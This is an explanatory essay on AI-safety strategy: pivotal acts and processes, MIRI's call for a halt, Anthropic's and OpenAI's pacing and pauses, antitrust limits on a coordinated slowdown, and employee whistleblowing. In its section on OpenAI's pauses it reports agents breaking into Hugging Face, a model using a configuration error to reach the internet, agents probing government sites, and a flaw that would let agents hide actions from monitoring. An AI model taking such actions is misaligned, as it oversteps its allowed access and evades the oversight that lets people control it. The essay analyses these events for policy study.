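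A commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts are not committing a fallacy. In the commenter's view, they imagine a world much like the present one, where most organisations are not worried about extinction, and telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they cannot make the United Nations care. The commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another reader suspected that many supporters would admit that a pivotal act will probably fail, but think regulation is even less likely to work. If so, the two sides are comparing small probabilities. Critch called the options for regulation viable but did not estimate how likely his own route was to succeed.

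A different commenter described a trade-off between technical ability and political power. Someone with unlimited technical ability would need no allies, and someone with unlimited political power would need no AI. Real plans need some of each, and the less a group has of one, the more it needs of the other. The commenter added that a shock such as COVID-19 can change politicians' priorities without making them wiser. People who had planned emergency vaccine trials and built factories in advance would have found approval much easier to get once the pandemic began. By the same reasoning, work on regulation might look futile for years and then suddenly become useful.

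One reader also doubted the claim, which Critch accepts, that a safe first project would not prevent a later unsafe one. The reader asked why a safe leading project could not protect people while other projects continued, by producing vaccines against engineered viruses, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked, and helping rivals reach agreements. This is defensive acceleration led by one company. The reader then noted that safety takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the safe one. Whether anyone needs a pivotal act depends a great deal on whether a modest lead in defensive AI is enough to hold off an attacker. If it is, the argument of "AGI Ruin" fails at its second step.

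Critch accepts force in some cases. He thinks humanity should develop precise ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet or a country building AGI unsafely, because they would do less damage than explosives. But he objects to AI developers being the ones who prepare to use them, since they would be attacking their own competitors. If they relied on an AGI to do so, an already dangerous operation would also depend on a system that might be deceiving them.

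### The pivotal process

In June 2022, Critch followed his criticism with an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity has to change course and that no single act strong enough to bring this about is safe, but he takes this as a reason for no one to attempt the change alone. He uses "pivotal outcome" to mean the safer state of the world and "pivotal process" to mean a way of getting there in which many institutions each contribute a part.

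Critch illustrates this with an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices around the world shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on everybody, and a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the parts and installed them in their own jurisdictions. Critch asks readers to assume that the system would be enough, and he does not predict that humanity will manage the coordination. He claims only that the distributed route is safer, because it changes the world piece by piece, and more feasible, because it causes less alarm and does not require a laboratory staffed by people who think like villains.

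Yudkowsky responded by asking who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether anyone could be sure that the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and he thought Critch's proposal sounded less scary only because Critch had left it vague.

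This objection is strong against the immune system. Devices that can switch off computers in any country require either that country's consent or force, even if many builders share the construction. Sharing it does affect who controls the force. A state that installs and controls its own part can refuse to let the others use it, which makes a world dictatorship harder to establish. But that state can also protect a rogue project of its own, which makes evasion easier. Critch's process therefore gives up some protection against AI in exchange for some protection against tyranny, and he does not say how much of each.

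The example raised practical difficulties too. A commenter who had spent a career on hardware and software systems asked what evidence of a rogue AI would even look like, and what would happen if the network wrongly identified a machine in China or Russia. This commenter wanted people to review every alert before anyone acted on it. Another participant set out four possibilities:

- The detector is imprecise and quick to act, so it shuts down practically everything.
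- The detector is imprecise and slow to act, so a rogue AI can go unnoticed.
- The detector is precise but never changes, so its designers must have got a very hard task right for all future AI.
- The detector is precise because its designers keep updating it, so an attacker can try to corrupt the updates.

A lone project that wanted to police the world would face the same four possibilities, with fewer outsiders to catch its errors.

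Perhaps the most useful comment was that the two sides should argue about particular outcomes. After the standard pivotal act, no other party has the hardware to build an AGI, so it is at least clear why the world would be safe. The commenter did not know of any equally concrete outcome that a distributed process could plausibly reach, and without one, the general advantages of processes are irrelevant. This is a fair criticism of Critch's post, which offers a placeholder instead of a detailed process, but someone else might be able to design one in enough detail to judge.

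### Heroic acts and nuclear power plants

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on alignment and complex systems in Prague, wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" altogether. In the comments on Raemon's post, he wrote that it draws an artificial line between a few enormous actions and everything else, and that it encourages people to invent heroic plans. He argued that complex systems are mostly made safer in other ways. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points, adding layers of defence and preventing one failure from setting off the next. Kulveit granted that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the plant down safely, but he claimed that most of the safety comes from other measures. He also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

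Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, replied that these are very general rules of thumb, and that if AGI is an exception, people who rely on them will get no warning and will die. He thought the lack of past pivotal acts was weak evidence, because AGI has no close precedent and its effects depend on facts about computer science and the habits of engineers. He also suspected that gradual plans seem more hopeful because their supporters never make them concrete enough for the problems to show. Kulveit objected that he had said "mostly" and was not asking anyone to ignore details. He believed the world could turn towards safety smoothly, without any event that people would recognise as decisive at the time. For instance, developers might adopt alignment methods because aligned systems perform better, although he did not claim this incentive would be enough.

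Yudkowsky's deck of cards illustrates the disagreement. If nine aces in ten are black, forty-three separate measures that each removed 5 per cent of the remaining risk would reduce the chance of a black ace from 90 to about 10 per cent. That matches the effect of the pivotal card, but no single measure would lower the chance by more than 4.5 percentage points. Restricting the term "pivotal act" is a good way to exclude the paper on truck drivers, but it could also lead people to reject all forty-three measures one at a time.

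The calculation works only if each measure still removes its 5 per cent after the others are in place. In a power plant, engineers can often arrange this by giving the layers different weaknesses. But a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a reactor, might try to get round its safeguards. If one strategy defeats all forty-three measures, their combined effect is close to nothing. Kulveit's analogy is therefore more convincing for AI systems that people can still contain and correct than for the kind that Yudkowsky and Bensinger expect.

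Kulveit and Bensinger continued their dispute under Critch's second post. Kulveit traced it to prior beliefs about whether change tends to be smooth or to come in sharp turns, and about how likely disaster is if nobody does anything unusual. The second belief matters because someone who is almost certain of disaster will welcome a gamble that a slightly more hopeful person would refuse. Bensinger disagreed that a pivotal act is a gamble and compared it to a specific key for a specific lock. He expects AGI to be an invention that starts working at a particular time and is powerful at once, which would leave only a few years to act.

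Bensinger also distinguished between making a project safer and making the world safer. When American regulators delayed COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could cause, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Likewise, a careful AI project that submits to more committees is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but it may finish too late to prevent someone else's. This is a good reason not to burden the most careful project with pointless steps. But every project believes it is the careful one, so this is a poor reason to exempt a project from outside checks.

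Kulveit and Bensinger did not persuade each other. Kulveit put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at roughly 2 to 5 per cent. Bensinger thought that, if anything saves the future, the chance of it being a pivotal process was about the same. He proposed that each side publicly encourage people to consider the other's approach. He feared that a stigma on pivotal acts would leave humanity unprepared if one turned out to be necessary. Another commenter thought the stigma was deserved, because decision makers will not trust a community that plans to act without them.

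### Whether any single act has to be pivotal

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, shared much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that AI could deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, that the world might respond badly even if everyone agreed on the danger, and that deciding not to build powerful AI would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed. He had once put the chance that humanity would meet such a challenge at 50 per cent, but he lowered that estimate because of the response to COVID-19.

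But Christiano denies that any particular act has to be pivotal. Aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research and convincingly demonstrate how dangerous unaligned ones are. They could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Each of these reduces the danger somewhat, and enough of them together could reduce it greatly. He therefore disputes Yudkowsky's claim that a safe AI in one place does nothing about an unsafe one elsewhere. He expects AI to become very useful for research before it can overpower humanity, so many moderately capable systems would have time to help. If the dangerous abilities arrive first or all at once, most of that help comes too late.

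Christiano's second objection is that a laboratory able to restrict everyone else's access to powerful computers would have overwhelming force. It could use that force to dictate a new world order, and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond. Preferring this route to ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence about the details of politics. Christiano concedes that strict limits on computing would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he puts their probability well above Yudkowsky's overall probability of survival.

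*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) collects the responses of eight team members, speaking for themselves, to each point in "AGI Ruin". The need for a pivotal act was among the points they disagreed with most. They agreed that the acute risk period, in which somebody could build an unaligned AI that destroys the world, has to end, but they did not agree that a few people have to end it with one sudden act of their own. One thought that a strategy at human speed, which people could understand, would probably be enough. Another reversed Yudkowsky's picture, saying that a tiny group wants to build an extremely ambitious and dangerous AGI while the vast majority of people would rather have many limited systems, so the task is to help that majority get its way.

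The team disagreed more about the steps leading to the conclusion. Some members thought cooperation could prevent or delay AGI, and one suggested that an agreement among Western laboratories might be enough, especially if AGI was close. Others accepted that no weak AI could stop every other project. Several agreed with Yudkowsky that a pivotal act in his sense would be dangerous, but rejected the assumption that anybody needs to perform one. Eight employees of one company don't represent the whole field, and a company that hopes to build AGI has its own reasons to dislike a plan for destroying AGI projects. But their comments show that people can take the technical danger very seriously without accepting the plan.

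### Acting without deciding the future

Christiano's point about force has a moral side, since few people would want a handful of programmers to decide humanity's future. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, responded to this worry in "Don't leave your fingerprints on the future" (October 2022). He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but he saw none, so he thought whoever was able to prevent the catastrophe would have to do it. He agreed, though, that a small group must not decide how the future goes. He thought it should end the immediate danger and leave the larger questions to everyone else, without locking in its own moral opinions or those of the present generation, which may well be mistaken.

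The same restraint also has a technical reason. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky asks what pivotal act would let an AI do one thing and leave other things alone, making it much safer to build. An AI with one limited task may not need the full understanding of human values that an AI running the world would need.

Stopping a danger is different from ruling the world, but under Soares's plan only the group's own good intentions would prevent it from doing both. The AI that stops rival projects could do much else, and nobody outside the group would be strong enough to resist. Even a group that kept its promise would decide who may build advanced AI and for how long, and that alone would shape the future a great deal. Soares's proposal makes a pivotal act less objectionable if good people carry it out, but it offers no way to tell beforehand whether they are good.

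### From a pivotal act to an international halt

Yudkowsky and MIRI later turned from AI projects to governments. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares then wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was published in 2025, the same year as MIRI's draft treaty.

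MIRI's edition of "AGI Ruin", which cites a 2023 public statement on extinction risk, keeps most of the old premises. It still includes the time limit, the point that a weak AI leaves the danger in place, and the claim that an AI strong enough to end the danger can't be safe merely by being weak. It also still calls for a single very large task, although "pivotal use" has mostly replaced "pivotal act". MIRI now asks governments for a halt. The 2022 version already included one as the only exception to the time limit, but Yudkowsky described it as a condition that the world was nowhere near meeting.

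MIRI's shift from a pivotal act to a halt follows from the argument once alignment looks unlikely to be ready in time. If nobody knows how to safely build an AI capable of a pivotal act, then carrying out the act means taking the risk it is meant to remove. Governments already have inspectors, courts and armies, and could in principle stop AI projects without a superintelligence. MIRI had to revise its estimate of what politics could achieve. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people could not solve the problem with the means they had, because others of equal strength opposed them. Supporters of a halt have to believe that enough of those opponents can change their minds. Christiano had made much the same comparison in 2022, when he judged that a policy success, however unusual, was more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was.

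The questions Yudkowsky put to Critch now apply to Yudkowsky's own proposal for a halt. He answered one of them in *Time*, writing that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. A halt removes the need to trust one company's AI and motives. But it requires every country able to build a superintelligence to agree or submit, and a single hidden project could defeat it.

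## One careful company at the front of the race

A company can also try to make AI safer by leading the race without stopping anyone else. It trains the most capable models, takes more care than its rivals would, and uses its position to change what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on versions of this idea. This plan requires less of a single actor than a pivotal act does, because the company doesn't need overwhelming power over its competitors. But the company still has to bring about most of the improvement in safety, either through its own work or by influencing others.

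OpenAI's April 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. On this view, it doesn't matter which company leads, provided the leader is careful. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has never invoked the clause. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race by September 2026, and OpenAI was still competing with it.

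Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated the company's argument that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice.

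A company in the lead could reduce the danger by using its extra time for safety work, setting standards that rivals copy, or gaining influence over governments.

### Spending the lead

A company that is six months ahead can stop for six months before a rival working at a constant pace catches up. If it instead slows to half its rival's speed, the lead lasts a year, and if it works 10 per cent more slowly than its rival, the lead lasts five years.

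OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare public estimate of how much computing power a safety measure uses. It estimates that monitoring the company's models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. A company that used all its computing power to run and monitor models could therefore do five-sixths as much work as it could without monitoring. If progress fell in proportion, a six-month lead over a rival that did no monitoring would last three years. Most companies would slow down less, since monitoring covers only part of what they do.

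Stopping uses up a company's lead much faster than monitoring does. No company is far enough ahead to pause for the decades of research that Barnett and Scher think may be necessary. A lead of some months gives a company time for better security, closer monitoring and a period of testing, but it is enough time to solve alignment only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

The plan also depends on rivals not narrowing the lead. They can hire the leader's staff, copy its methods, steal its models, or speed up when they see a chance to overtake. Losing even a month of the lead may matter more than it used to, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer contributes per day, although it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

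### Setting standards that rivals copy

Safety work at one company protects the world only if the other developers use it too. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful company with a 2.5 per cent chance is deciding whether to join them.

| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 18.5% |
| It joins and nobody copies it | 20.6% |
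| It joins and two rivals halve their risk | 16.4% |
| It joins and all four rivals halve their risk | 11.9% |
| A fifth developer with a 5% risk joins instead | 22.6% |

Joining raises the total risk unless the careful company gets each of its four rivals to cut its own risk from 5 to about 4.4 per cent or less. But if it takes the place of a careless company, the total falls from 22.6 to 20.6 per cent even if nobody copies anything. The case for Anthropic therefore depends a good deal on whether its staff, money and customers would otherwise have gone to a less careful company, and also on how much its presence speeds up the race. If the extra competition raised each rival's risk from 5 to 6 per cent, the total would be 23.9 per cent, higher than any figure in the table.

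The company doesn't need a long lead to set a standard. It has to do well enough that rivals can see caution has not ruined it, and the practice has to be easy enough for them to adopt. Access for outside evaluators seems to be such a practice. In September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to let independent teams check their safety work from inside their offices. Anthropic's version includes desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is good evidence that rivals will copy a promise, but the practice becomes hard only when an evaluator wants to publish something the company would rather keep quiet.

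### Influence over governments

A leading company can also ask governments to impose on everyone rules that would put the company at a disadvantage if it followed them alone. For this to work, the company must be close enough to the front that officials need its knowledge, it must be willing to support rules that hurt its own business, and its rivals must fail to block them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supports state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois and calls for testing AI models along the lines of American aviation regulation.

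Commercial success draws more attention to such a company but makes it harder to trust. Karpf points out that while Anthropic was asking for a slower race, it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He objects that the companies should not regulate themselves, an objection that does not depend on Amodei being insincere. An official who cannot tell a genuine warning from an attempt to hold back competitors may discount both.

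### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have certain safeguards ready for each increase in a model's dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said it would pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. From the start, Anthropic could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

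Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause alone. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do. It still promises to delay development when it sees a significant risk of catastrophe, but only if it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

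Anthropic explained that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not provide the strongest safeguards without help, the clearest example being protection against theft by a hostile state. Its main argument was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company would not have helped anyone by stopping training.

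The arithmetic partly supports Anthropic. If one of five equal developers stops for good, the total risk falls by only about four percentage points. That is still a large benefit, and the company should continue only if its work makes the other developers safer by at least as much.

The promise is conditional on a significant lead, which no company has in a close race, so it does not apply when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Two careful companies that are level at the front might both continue, even though either would have stopped if it had been well ahead. Anthropic also judges its own lead, so a rival cannot count on it to stop.

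### The restricted release of Mythos

Two months after that revision, Anthropic held back a model anyway. On 7 April 2026 it announced that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies could use Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that no AI company had released a new model in this way before. OpenAI had come close in February, with an invitation-only programme that gave security researchers access to more capable or less restricted models.

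Anthropic probably gave up less by restricting the model than it appears. The company also described the model as very expensive to run and wanted to make it more efficient before any general release, so it could not have sold it widely right away. In June it released a safer version, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The defenders' exclusive access to a model of that class had lasted about two months.

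Anthropic's technical lead was short too. In June, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. OpenAI seems to have caught up faster than that. Its agents carried out a real attack in July. On 7 August, four months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. The companies use different scales, so these dates don't show exactly when OpenAI caught up.

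A four-month lead can be valuable to defenders who know which software to repair, but it is much less useful to a hospital or a small town that was never on the list. OpenAI raised a related objection in its cybersecurity action plan, arguing against confining the strongest abilities to a few selected organisations as well as against unrestricted release. OpenAI had a competing product to promote, but the objection is still reasonable, because a short lead protects people only if the defences spread faster than the ability to attack.

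### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI slowed some of its own work in the summer of 2026. In July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August it slowed the release of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

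On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Many other jobs involving Astra were queued to move to more secure computers, with safety research first. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the company never stopped entirely, and some training of Astra itself continued.

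OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had previously missed some of the training and testing in which models used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20 per cent overhead is for this system.

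In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. On 25 September the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

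OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, six days later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it first barred frontier training from the internet and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming. It disclosed the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

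The two-week pause and the September halt add up to about 20 days, or a ninth of a six-month lead. The hold on the largest run probably caused a longer delay, but OpenAI has not said how long.

### The coordinated slowdown

Altman had already said on a podcast after the Hugging Face break-in that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In the same week, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who signed. In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI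 training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

On 12 September, Amodei called for the companies to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. OpenAI's policy chief soon confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Although the leaders had agreed that the race was too fast, no joint halt followed, and each company still chose its own speed. News reports of OpenAI's September halt mention no rival that stopped with it. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles, which include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

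American antitrust law was one obstacle. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks like one. In June, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Safety may not be a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

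Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations between rivals, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to slow down, and asked for triple damages. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down on its own.

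The government offered little help. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for regulation, though he was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. President Trump had already told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Constantin points out that the companies could not have asked for an individual exemption in Europe, because the EU stopped granting them in 2004.

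These suspicions have some basis. Four companies that agree to slow down can also save money, keep prices up and protect their position against newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks. But as the plaintiffs read the law, a company may stop alone, which does little about the danger from its rivals, and it risks triple damages if it first asks them to stop too.

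Companies may be able to get around this by watching one another and pacing themselves without any agreement, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to respond to one another's public conduct. Evaluators working inside every company could supply the necessary information by publishing what they find. But companies would have little legal room to do this, since the plaintiffs in the lawsuit present a series of public statements as an agreement.

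### Can a company stop alone?

OpenAI's pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. The company gave up training time even though no law required it to and no rival had promised to do the same. It delayed its most advanced work twice within three months, and kept its largest run on hold after the two-week pause had ended.

But OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop. Its models had attacked another company and got past OpenAI's own controls. Even a firm indifferent to others would want to repair its systems before its agents caused more damage, lawsuits and embarrassment. Both pauses followed an incident and ended once OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs. A harder test would be whether a company pauses when its own systems are secure, the danger is mainly to other people, and a rival is about to overtake it. OpenAI has not faced that choice in public, and Anthropic's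 revised policy no longer commits it to stopping in that situation.

Outsiders also could not tell whether the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, the day before OpenAI disclosed the restart, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review shows that OpenAI let outsiders look for faults and publish them, which many companies would refuse, but the evaluators had no say in when training resumed.

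The company makes that decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for advanced models, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August. As long as this arrangement lasts, the executives who have to answer for lost time also decide when to end a pause.

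## The employee who warns or resigns

When executives misjudge a danger, their own employees are often the first to notice. Most employees have no authority to stop a training run or change a law, and can only inform people who do. A plan that relies on such a warning expects one person's act to set off everybody else's. The warning reduces the risk only if five things happen in order:

1. Somebody sees the danger.
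2. That person can prove it, or is credible enough without proof.
3. They tell a body that is able to act.
4. The body believes them.
5. The body acts.

In 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger by warning managers who could have delayed it, but he did not persuade them.

Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole chain then succeeds 17 per cent of the time. A law that got every such employee to report to the right body would raise this to 24 per cent. But if the body acts on only one in five of the warnings it believes, the chain succeeds 5 per cent of the time without the law and 7 per cent with it.

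Having more witnesses mostly helps with the early steps. If ten employees know of a danger and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. But if they would all report to the same regulator and it has no power to act, the extra reports don't help.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The possibility of exit makes managers take complaints more seriously. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

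A whistleblower discloses facts that others can check, and may keep the job. A person who resigns in protest leaves and then speaks from outside. Whistleblowers usually have stronger proof, because they have documents or can say where to find them. People who resign can show they are sincere by giving up money, but they may have nothing new to disclose, and what they know soon goes out of date.

OpenAI employees both resigned and gave warnings in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, left and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Other insiders filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging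 that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Both disputes concerned the right to give warnings, and the terms of a contract are much easier to prove than a forecast about superintelligence.

Hirschman also noticed that exit is incomplete when an organisation's output affects everyone. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town with bad public schools. A researcher who leaves a frontier company is still in as much danger from its models. In such cases, Hirschman thought it made sense to resign in protest and keep fighting from outside rather than leave quietly.

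### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He said he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

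The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives the same number as views over several days, which is probably more accurate, since one person can view a post many times. Coxon told ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) that he had not expected a big response and that the timing must have been right.

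Coxon's post offered little proof, since it described what people in the industry believed and disclosed no document or incident. A company with thousands of employees will probably have someone alarmed enough to resign even if the danger is small, so one resignation is weak evidence of danger. Coxon did make a financial sacrifice for his statement, giving up his Anthropic shares after only four months at the company (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

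The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, provided much of the missing support. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody can test. His admission that there is no plan is better evidence, because he would know if one existed and because the admission embarrassed an employer that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

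David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

### What Congress did

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. Several promoted bills they had already written. These were the main proposals that month:

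| Proposal | Main supporters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Federal evaluation programme | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Assess and monitor AI systems |
| Kill-switch bill | Representatives Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Require a shutdown switch that people control |
| Frontier Act | Representatives Trahan (Democrat) and Obernolte (Republican) | Regulate AI comprehensively |
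| Pause bill | Senator Sanders (independent) and Representative Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Select committee on AI | Senator Gallego and Representative Lieu (Democrats) | Give one committee the subject |

The News International also reported that Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were sponsoring a Senate bill that would let regulators block catastrophically risky models. Thune led the Senate's Republican majority, so his support would have mattered a lot, but Solender's reports from the same week do not mention the bill.

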